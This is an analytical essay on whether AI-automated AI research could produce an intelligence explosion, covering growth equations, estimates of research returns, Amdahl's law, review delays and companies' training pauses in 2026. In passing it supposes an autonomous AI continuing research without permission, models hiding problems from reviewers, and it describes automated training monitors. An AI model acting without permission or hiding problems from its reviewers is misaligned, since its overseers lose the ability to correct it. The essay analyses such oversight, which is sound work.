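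The same pressure may also push companies to let AI choose the tasks. Drexler thinks competition gives them little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can judge an AI's advice before they take it. His argument is persuasive for decisions that a company makes once a year, but less so for choosing the next experiment, where waiting for a person could leave thousands of expensive chips idle. The two kinds of decision may not stay separate, because if research speeds up enough, a company will have to make its yearly decisions every month.

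Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike some of the effects. So a loop of non-autonomous tools might soon become autonomous. But in that case the acceleration would have come first and led to the autonomy.

### What autonomy would add

The most obvious gain from an AI that chose its own next task is speed, because it wouldn't have to wait for someone to read a report or come back from the weekend. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time taken to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If people needed a month to approve each new generation of models, there could be at most twelve generations a year, which would rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense. An intelligence explosion would still be possible, because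 if each generation brought as much progress as a year used to, a decade's worth would arrive in ten months.

Autonomy would also widen the search for improvements, because an AI with its own research programme could investigate things that engineers had not thought to ask about. How useful this is depends on the AI's judgement. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had plenty of freedom but persisted with bad ideas.

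The largest difference is that a company can end a non-autonomous loop by assigning no more work, while an autonomous AI might carry on without permission if it could get the chips. Narayanan thinks people can keep control as long as they can step in at enough points in the process, but that they could lose it if the loop is fully closed. He would rather governments regulate such loops than limit computing power. But a company that expects its rivals to continue may keep going for commercial reasons, even if its models would stop as soon as anyone asked.

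Autonomy wouldn't make the research itself easier. With the same abilities and chips, an AI would face the same problems whether it or an engineer had chosen them. An autonomous AI would save time and look in unexpected places, but it would otherwise get no more out of each experiment. If each improvement does too little to help find the next, an autonomous AI would slow down too.

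## What has to be true for the feedback to accelerate?

Better AI speeds up AI research, but the research also gets harder as it goes on. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is larger.

Forethought illustrates this with a simple model in which AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and progress comes from writing papers. It begins with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling in efficiency allows four, and so on.

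Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and each researcher writes one paper a month. If the first doubling takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, then one researcher completes the first in two months, two researchers complete the second in three months, and four complete the third in four and a half months. Progress slows despite the feedback, because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

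Now suppose the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. Research still gets harder, but the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to improve AI.

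He illustrated it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The important number, *k*, is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. While *k* was below 1, the neutron count rose a little each time Enrico Fermi's team pulled the control rod further out, and then levelled off. At a *k* of 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

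The comparison shows that a small change in the strength of feedback can completely change the result. But in a reactor with a steady *k* above 1, the reaction only grows exponentially. For AI progress to keep accelerating, each doubling has to take less time than the last.

Yudkowsky set out three views of how large the returns are. The most pessimistic is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further gain, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. A middle view, which he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, is based on the world economy. People have reinvested their discoveries for many decades, and the economy has grown roughly exponentially, so AI might raise the growth rate without setting off an explosion. The most optimistic view is based on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo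 sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to produce.

None of these comparisons involves AI research, and Yudkowsky calls the short version of the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He wanted people to turn such views into explicit curves that historical data could contradict. Later work on intelligence explosions has mostly done this with an equation from economics.

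### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

- *A* is the level of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given chip. *dA/dt* is the speed at which it improves.
- *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
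- *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many to double the speed.
- *β* (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every month. At β = 1, each doubling takes that team twice as long as the last.

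Now assume that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. If a software improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort therefore grows in proportion to software, or R = cA, where *c* is a constant. The rest is algebra:

1. Replacing R with cA gives dA/dt = δc^λ A^(1+λ−β).
2. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, (dA/dt)/A = δc^λ A^(λ−β).
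3. This growth rate rises as A rises only if λ − β is positive, which means that λ is greater than β.
4. If we define *r* as λ/β, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

If a fixed number of people did the research instead, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(−β) and fall with every improvement. Automation adds λ to the exponent, because every improvement also enlarges the workforce. The condition r > 1 means this gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

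The ratio r, known as the returns to research effort, also has a more practical meaning. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.5, doubling the effort makes software about 2.8 times as good. This means that researchers can estimate r from past progress, even though people did the work. (Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β instead. That also has to be above 1 for acceleration, but the two numbers are otherwise different.)

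The weakest step is probably R = cA. The equation makes sense when better software makes AI cheaper to run, but better software can also make AI more capable. Chan and colleagues treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a proportionately larger number of older AIs, which they admit is "potentially questionable". Even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case the equation underestimates the effect of greater capability. Ord therefore thinks the equation describes a "labour explosion" better than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

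### How the doublings add up

Each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. For example, suppose that λ = 1, so that β = 1/r, and that the first doubling takes four months.

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. The doublings take 4 months, 3.2 months, 2.5 months, 2 months and so on, and the whole endless series adds up to

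4 / (1 − 0.794) ≈ 19 months.

At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. If the first takes 4 months, the next three take about 4.8, 5.7 and 6.7 months. Software keeps improving, but the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

| Improvement in software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 14 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 64 times | 39 months | 24 months | 15 months |
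| 512 times | 79 months | 36 months | 17 months |

The three cases look similar at first. An eightfold improvement takes 10 months if progress is accelerating and 14 if it is slowing down, and noisy measurements would make it hard to tell which was happening. If progress were accelerating, most of the acceleration would already have happened by the time the difference was obvious.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. If λ were 0.5 and r still 1.5, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and all the doublings together would take about 37 months instead of 19.

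Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes only a month, because automation has already given research a large boost. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even so, software gets about 30 times better in a bit under a year. Forethought thinks that might be similar to how much leading AI systems improved in 2025, when more and better chips also helped.

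### Why nothing becomes infinite

At r = 1.5, the equation implies infinitely good software after 19 months. This follows from assuming that r never changes and that a round of improvement can be arbitrarily short. About five days before the end, software would be doubling in less than a day, and a few doublings later, every few hours. Real progress would slow down long before it became that fast.

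The software could run out of room to improve. A fixed stock of chips must have some best possible use, and r would have to fall to zero as software approached it. Ord points out that progress could also stop earlier, because the best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible AI on the same chips, or because there might be no data from which to learn certain skills. An explosion could therefore end well short of any limit on intelligence.

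Each round of the loop also takes some minimum time. If each round improves software by the same percentage and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential. Ord finds this quite plausible and describes an explosion in phases. Progress speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, continues for a while at a steady, much faster rate, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

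So progress can accelerate without reaching infinity in a finite time. If software improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, each doubling would take less time than the last, but the level of software would still be finite on any given date. A growth rate that rises for a few months therefore doesn't show that a singularity is coming, even in the mathematical sense.

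A real infinity can also be harmless. Suppose someone measures AI by the average time between its mistakes on a certain kind of task. If the AI became perfectly reliable at that task, this measure would become infinite, while the percentage of correct answers would only rise to 100. Ord warns that METR's popular "time horizon", which is based on the length of tasks AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this and could become infinite while the AI still lacked other important abilities.

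### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The 2025 Forethought study, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm got 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though Eth and Davidson put little trust in this number.

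They also collected more careful estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, for particular kinds of software:

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider the estimate for image recognition the most relevant to leading AI systems. Its 90% range, 0.8 to 2.4, spans the threshold. The estimates leave out improvements that developers make to models after the main training, and they measure gains in efficiency but not new abilities. Eth and Davidson think adjusting for each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

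These large adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. Eth and Davidson then make another in the opposite direction, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year and might have found fewer improvements without it. Assuming a fixed stock of chips, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and combined it with existing estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4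 to 2.7.

Ho and Whitfill are not very confident in these numbers, though they seem to support the idea of an accelerating loop. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer design uses "residual connections" inspired by work on computer vision. If research across all the relevant fields grew more slowly than the number of language-model papers, the true r would be higher. Their data on software are also poor. They had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume steady progress.

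Their second method uses OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, their figures imply that effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They estimate that software efficiency improved about threefold a year. This is slightly slower than effort grew, so r is just under 1.

But the rate of software improvement is uncertain. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves about every 4.5 months. That is about a sixfold gain in efficiency a year. If we use this sixfold gain instead of the threefold one and change nothing else, r rises from just under 1, where the feedback fades, to about 1.6, where it accelerates.

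Other errors could push r either way:

- *Too high.* Software and computing power improved together, so some apparent software progress may really have come from having more chips. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in little runs.
- *Too low.* Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and the better tools that people build around a model.
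- *Unclear.* The estimates measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on the cost of running one. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

Taken together, the estimates make an r above 1 somewhat more likely than not, provided that AI researchers can run the experiments they need. But Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed supply of computing power could cut r by a factor of three, which would put all their central estimates below 1.

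Chan and colleagues also use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up if r stayed constant and nothing else slowed it. They average the estimates across the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The pace of progress would then rise tenfold in about a year and a half, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

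A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, though. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast, even though one would expect some of them to get in each other's way. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold increase would take nearly two years, which is still very fast, so the unusual value of λ matters less than whether r is really above 1.

More historical data of the same kind may not settle the matter. Economists developed the equation for inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion could multiply the number of researchers many times over. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments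 take time. They think we would now learn more from experiments, such as randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets and measuring how much each discovers.

### If ideas get harder to find

A common objection to an intelligence explosion is that research has diminishing returns. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond. People catch the easy fish first, and the remaining fish are deeper and harder to fool.

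In several fields, research has come to produce less for each dollar spent. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers had to spend far more to keep up with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

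Thorstad adds that this would also apply to AI systems doing the research, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from who works on it. He warns that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many rounds of improvement.

All of this may be true, and progress could still accelerate, because r already includes the growing difficulty of research, which β measures. Difficulty compounds, as Thorstad says, but the workforce compounds too. In the example with r = 1.5, β is two thirds, so each doubling of software takes about 59% more work than the one before. After ten doublings, the next one takes about a hundred times as much work as the first. But the software is then about a thousand times better, so the same chips run a thousand times as many researchers, and progress is about ten times as fast.

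Moore's law illustrates this, and may count against Thorstad's argument. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. Forethought gives similar figures for computing hardware, about 7 historically and about 5 for AI chips, although it thinks they may be somewhat too high. Chip research had excellent returns even though its productivity fell. The feedback didn't accelerate because people still had to do some of the research, and their effort grew much more slowly than the chips improved.

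Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already include diminishing returns. The remaining objection is that r has to *stay* above 1. All the estimates come from a limited range of past progress, and an explosion might take software far beyond it. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Chalmers, who defended the claim that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. One example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement.

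Population growth shows that acceleration may not continue. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 fitted the acceleration with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. But growth slowed, and according to the projection Thorstad cites, the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall, but sees no reason for this to happen just above human level. People are probably not the most intelligent creatures possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. AI that can automate research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests there is a lot of waste to remove. These are good reasons to think there is room for improvement, but they are weaker evidence about r, because a large improvement might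 be possible and still be very hard to find.

It is also unclear how much more intelligent a given gain in efficiency would make AI. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in many fields, including chess, where ratings rise by a roughly constant amount each year. Ord shows that whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means that a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds are the right scale for intelligence, and no one has found one that is. The estimates of r avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, but they do not show what a thousandfold gain in efficiency would allow AI to do.

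An explosion may not need r to stay above 1 for very long. Suppose r is 1.5 until software is 64 times better, which takes about 15 months in the earlier example, and then suddenly falls to 0.8. Progress is by then four times as fast as it was at the start. It takes another 19 months to slow to its original pace, and in that time software becomes another 256 times better. Thorstad's argument is stronger against growth that continues until machines are vastly more intelligent than people than it is against a burst of a year or two, which could still be long enough to transform AI.

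## Can it still explode if people keep part of the work?

The estimates of how fast software could double assumed that AI does all of the research. No company is close to that, and people may keep some of the work long after AI could do it. The *human share* is the fraction of AI research tasks that only people can do or that people keep for themselves.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days. AI could take over 90 days of the work, such as coding and running experiments, but only people can do the other ten days' work, such as deciding what to study. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days. If AI is a hundred times as fast, it takes 10.9 days. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

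This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI does a share α (alpha) of the work, and does it *s* times as fast as people would,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − α) + α/*s*).

However large *s* gets, the overall speed-up stays below 1/(1 − α). A hundredfold gain is possible only if the human share falls to 1%. Anthropic sees its code review bottleneck as an example of this limit, known as Amdahl's law.

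The law is strict because it assumes that nothing can replace the human work, which is often not quite true in research. Being able to run more experiments partly makes up for a shortage of good judgement, because a team that can run fifty large experiments doesn't have to think as hard about which ones to choose as a team that can run only one.

### How far plenty makes up for scarcity

*Task substitutability*, written σ_t (sigma), measures how well extra work on some research tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. At σ_t = 0, the tasks are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Between 0 and 1, extra work on the plentiful tasks helps, but less and less. At 1 or above, enough work on some tasks can make up for any shortage elsewhere.

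Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates the limit for values below 1. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for the tasks it can do, and the whole staff moves to the tasks that it can't. Research input can then reach at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ_t))

times what the same staff would supply without AI. At σ_t = 0 this is 1/(1 − α), the same as Amdahl's law. If people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ_t is 0.61, it is about 366.

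Getting near that ceiling takes a great deal of AI labour. The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a case where human staff keep a tenth of the tasks, and shows research input as a multiple of what the staff could supply alone.

| AI labour, compared with the human staff | σ_t = 0 | σ_t = 0.5 | σ_t = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 10 | 55 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 93 | 207 |
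| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | 366 |

σ_t hardly matters while AI labour is only ten times the human staff, but it matters a great deal once AI labour is abundant. Nobody has estimated it for research tasks. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, which allows anything from 0.17 to 0.83. These values are based on how well machines replace workers across whole economies, which may have little to do with AI research. The ceiling of 366 is only an illustration, since it would fall to 16 if σ_t were 0.17 and rise to about 760,000 if it were 0.83.

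Anthropic has described a future in which people still set research directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, a gain of 100 to 1,000 times would require the human share of tasks to be between 1% and 0.1%, which leaves hardly any room for setting directions. At σ_t = 0.61, people could keep between 17% and 7% of the tasks, provided that AI labour was practically unlimited. Anyone who finds Anthropic's scenario plausible is therefore assuming either that the human share is tiny or that extra AI work on the other tasks can make up quite well for the limited human work.

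### A burst that fades

The 366-fold ceiling applies to research input. Progress would speed up by less than that because researchers duplicate each other's work, which the growth equation represents with λ. If λ is 0.5, 366 times the input makes progress about 19 times as fast, and the tenfold input that Amdahl's law allows makes it only about 3 times as fast.

Ideas also keep getting harder to find. Let *A* be the level of software, starting at 1, and *R* the research input, also starting at 1. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to R^λ A^(−β). Once *R* is stuck at its ceiling, every improvement in software lowers the growth rate. It is back at its starting value when

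A = R^(λ/β) = R^r,

where *r* is the returns to research effort. This sets a limit on how much better software can get before the extra speed is gone:

| Returns to research effort (r) | Ceiling of 10 (σ_t = 0) | Ceiling of 366 (σ_t = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 times better | 110 times better |
| 1 | 10 times better | 366 times better |
| 1.5 | 32 times better | 7,000 times better |

By a recent and fairly high estimate, software normally improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a 32-fold improvement is about two years of progress, and a 7,000-fold improvement is about five. A fixed human share therefore allows a burst, possibly a very large one, but rules out endless acceleration. Five years of progress in several months would still be an intelligence explosion.

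### If the human share keeps shrinking

A fixed ceiling makes the burst fade, but the ceiling rises whenever AI learns to do a task that only people could do before. At σ_t = 0.61, each halving of the share of tasks people keep raises the ceiling almost sixfold, from 366 at 10% to about 2,200 at 5% and 13,000 at 2.5%.

Tadepalli's main result is that an explosion doesn't require full automation. People can always keep part of the work, as long as their share keeps shrinking fast enough and AI labour gets cheaper fast enough. Most earlier studies began with AI that already did everything, so they explained little about the years before full automation.

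In the model, the number of people and the stock of chips never change. Better AI helps research by raising *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of work a chip gets done on those tasks. These meanings are unusual, because an AI that could already write code and now writes better code on the same chips counts as more efficient, not more capable.

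Tadepalli separates the two because enough mediocre researchers can replace a genius in the usual growth equation, whereas more copies of an AI don't help with a task it can't do at all.

An explosion requires both of the following:

- *Enough capability returns.* Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the ceiling on research input more than doubles.
- *Enough efficiency returns.* Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour more than doubles.

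To put this in symbols, suppose that a 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human share by μ% and raises the AI labour from each chip by η%. Then

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ_t)β) and efficiency returns = λη / β,

and both have to be above 1. The efficiency returns are the familiar *r*, applied to the cost of running AI rather than training it.

Improvements in efficiency and capability can't substitute for each other. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI does its own tasks with fewer and fewer resources, but the tasks left to people hold back overall progress, which economists call the Baumol effect. If only capability improves quickly, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, like a firm that keeps opening branches without hiring anyone. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

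The capability condition can be met without the human share of the work ever reaching zero. At σ_t = 0.61, that share has to shrink by about 24% with each doubling of cumulative research effort, so a share that began at 10% would fall to about 7.6%, 5.8%, 4.4% and so on. At σ_t = 0, it would have to more than halve with each doubling.

### Measuring the two conditions

Each return compares how fast something has improved with how fast research effort has grown. To measure research effort, Tadepalli uses the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

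Tadepalli measures efficiency by combining four estimates of how quickly the resources needed for a fixed task fall. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the price of running openly available models. The cost of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of the computing power needed for training. Two of them show gains of 2.5 to 2.7 times a year. The third, which includes only improvements that help small and large models equally, shows a gain of just 2.6 times over the whole period from 2012 to 2023. The combined rate is about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than the growth in staff. The ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07.

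Capability is harder to measure, because there is no public record of which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own work on models into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only totals. Tadepalli instead starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's time) that an AI completes half the time, and reasons as follows:

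1. The time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software. The rest came from more computing power for training, which doesn't count here because the stock of chips is fixed.
3. Assume that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
4. Assume also that research hours are spread over short and long tasks in the same way as in METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

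Combined with the growth in staff and a σ_t of 0.61, this gives capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of research effort would cut the human share to about two fifths of its previous level and raise the ceiling 11-fold.

### An explosion in half the simulations

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with values drawn from a range for every input.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
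|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both, as an explosion requires | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which an explosion occurred, not the probability of one, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. The more reliable finding is that efficiency returns are the condition likelier to fail. They were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

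In the model, the human share of the work prevents an explosion in only about 15% of simulations, and that figure includes those in which efficiency fails too. Even if σ_t were 0, so that Amdahl's law applied in full, the best estimates of the other inputs would still give capability returns of about 1.35.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is less reliable than it looks, though. Step 4 relies on 96 tasks that people completed. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Tadepalli fits a curve to those 15 tasks and extends it to projects that take months. If the curve were fitted to tasks over one hour instead, each doubling of the horizon would automate 30% of the remaining work, not 60%. With that change and a σ_t of 0, the capability returns drop to about 0.5, and the human share would stop the explosion after all.

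METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring. Choosing a research direction has neither, and it isn't obvious that this kind of work has a measurable length. A company could trust AI with month-long assignments and still have people choose every one. If the last tasks that people do are of this kind, a longer time horizon may do little to shrink the human share of the work, and the rate at which that share fell in the past would be a poor guide to how fast it will fall in the future.

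The efficiency estimate could be too high or too low. The sixfold yearly gain that Chan and colleagues use would raise it from 1.07 to about 2.1, but that gain is for training AI, and the model requires a figure for running it. Tadepalli also leaves out AI with far better research judgement than any person, which would make an explosion more likely, and the need for computing power to run experiments, which would make one less likely.

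To prevent an explosion, Tadepalli suggests holding back efficiency rather than capability. At the best estimate, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough, but at the top of the interval the cut would have to be 60%. The advice is sound within the model, but it would be hard to follow because the cut might need to be that large and a company would give up savings on every chip it runs.

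### Time spent waiting for people

In the model, people do whatever AI can't. They might also keep tasks that AI could do well, because they want to stay in charge. A company can make a human step irreplaceable by requiring it. If every training run needs a person's approval, for example, extra coding can't substitute for that approval.

A step that people must do also sets a minimum time for each generation. Suppose that people spend six weeks reviewing each new generation of models before the company uses it to work on the next. Ten generations then take at least sixty weeks, even if AI does everything else instantly. Amdahl's law applies again, this time to weeks instead of tasks. If a generation used to take 26 weeks of research plus six of review, faster research could shorten the 32-week cycle to no less than six weeks.

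Anthropic has adopted a rule of this sort. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Over ten generations, the waiting would total at least twenty weeks. This slows progress only slightly now, since leading models take much longer than two weeks to develop, but it would become the main constraint if development took only days.

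A company could reduce the delay from reviews by putting more improvements into each generation, so that it needs fewer generations and fewer reviews. It could also keep working with the older model during a review, and lose only the extra help that the new one would have given. If each generation made the software twice as good and needed a six-week review, software could still improve about 400-fold in a year.

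Reviews might grow longer than six weeks, however, because a more capable model can do more kinds of damage and may be better at hiding problems. If each review took 20% longer than the last, ten of them would take three years. Reviewers would have to work faster to keep each review at six weeks, and they would probably need AI to do it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models during training and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. People still decide whether to pause, but AI does most of the monitoring. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. With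 a fixed stock of chips, that leaves somewhat less AI labour for research, but the loss doesn't grow with each generation of AI, so it wouldn't stop progress from accelerating.

### The case for co-improvement

Some researchers think keeping people involved would make progress faster as well as safer. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, argue for building AI specifically to do research with people. They want companies to create tests and training data for skills such as helping people define a problem, brainstorm solutions, design an experiment and work out why it failed. Companies improved AI's coding by targeting it directly, and Weston and Foerster expect the same approach to work for collaboration.

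They argue that people and AI would make faster progress together, because the two are currently good at different things and AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself fully. Past breakthroughs also took people a lot of effort and many wrong turns. Image recognition, for example, improved sharply when researchers had both ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, and AlexNet, a neural network that could make use of it. Anything that makes researchers better at finding such combinations should bring the next breakthrough sooner.

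On safety, they argue that people who take part at each step have more chances to notice a problem and change course. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that ignores what people need.

The safety argument for keeping people involved will probably last longer. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions". As that happens, people will contribute less to each decision while taking just as long to make it. A mixed team makes sense while models are mainly useful for a second opinion, as Claude was in early 2026. If models came to give better suggestions than people almost every time, waiting for a person would only slow the research down, and the reason to keep people involved would be control.

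Co-improvement wouldn't necessarily prevent an explosion. Weston and Foerster expect that, if it succeeds, it will lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself, just as pursuing self-improvement directly would. If they are right that collaboration is faster, co-improvement would produce that superintelligence sooner.

### The pressure to let go

Once keeping people involved slows the work, a company that does so may fall behind one that doesn't. Weston and Foerster say that the leading companies are "clearly aiming" for AI that improves itself. Anthropic has made a similar point about pausing. If one company stops alone, that mostly changes who is in front. Any company that carries on while the others stop could take the lead, and training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if its closest rivals verifiably did the same.

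But the companies' behaviour in 2026 doesn't fit a simple race. In August OpenAI slowed some of its training, a few days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic didn't follow at the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that in November the company delayed the start of pre-training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects that included alignment.

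Amodei said no particular incident prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but that he wants the industry to go slowly enough to develop AI safely.

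On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues the rules should apply to its rivals too, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it.

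### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused part of its research twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones. It said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

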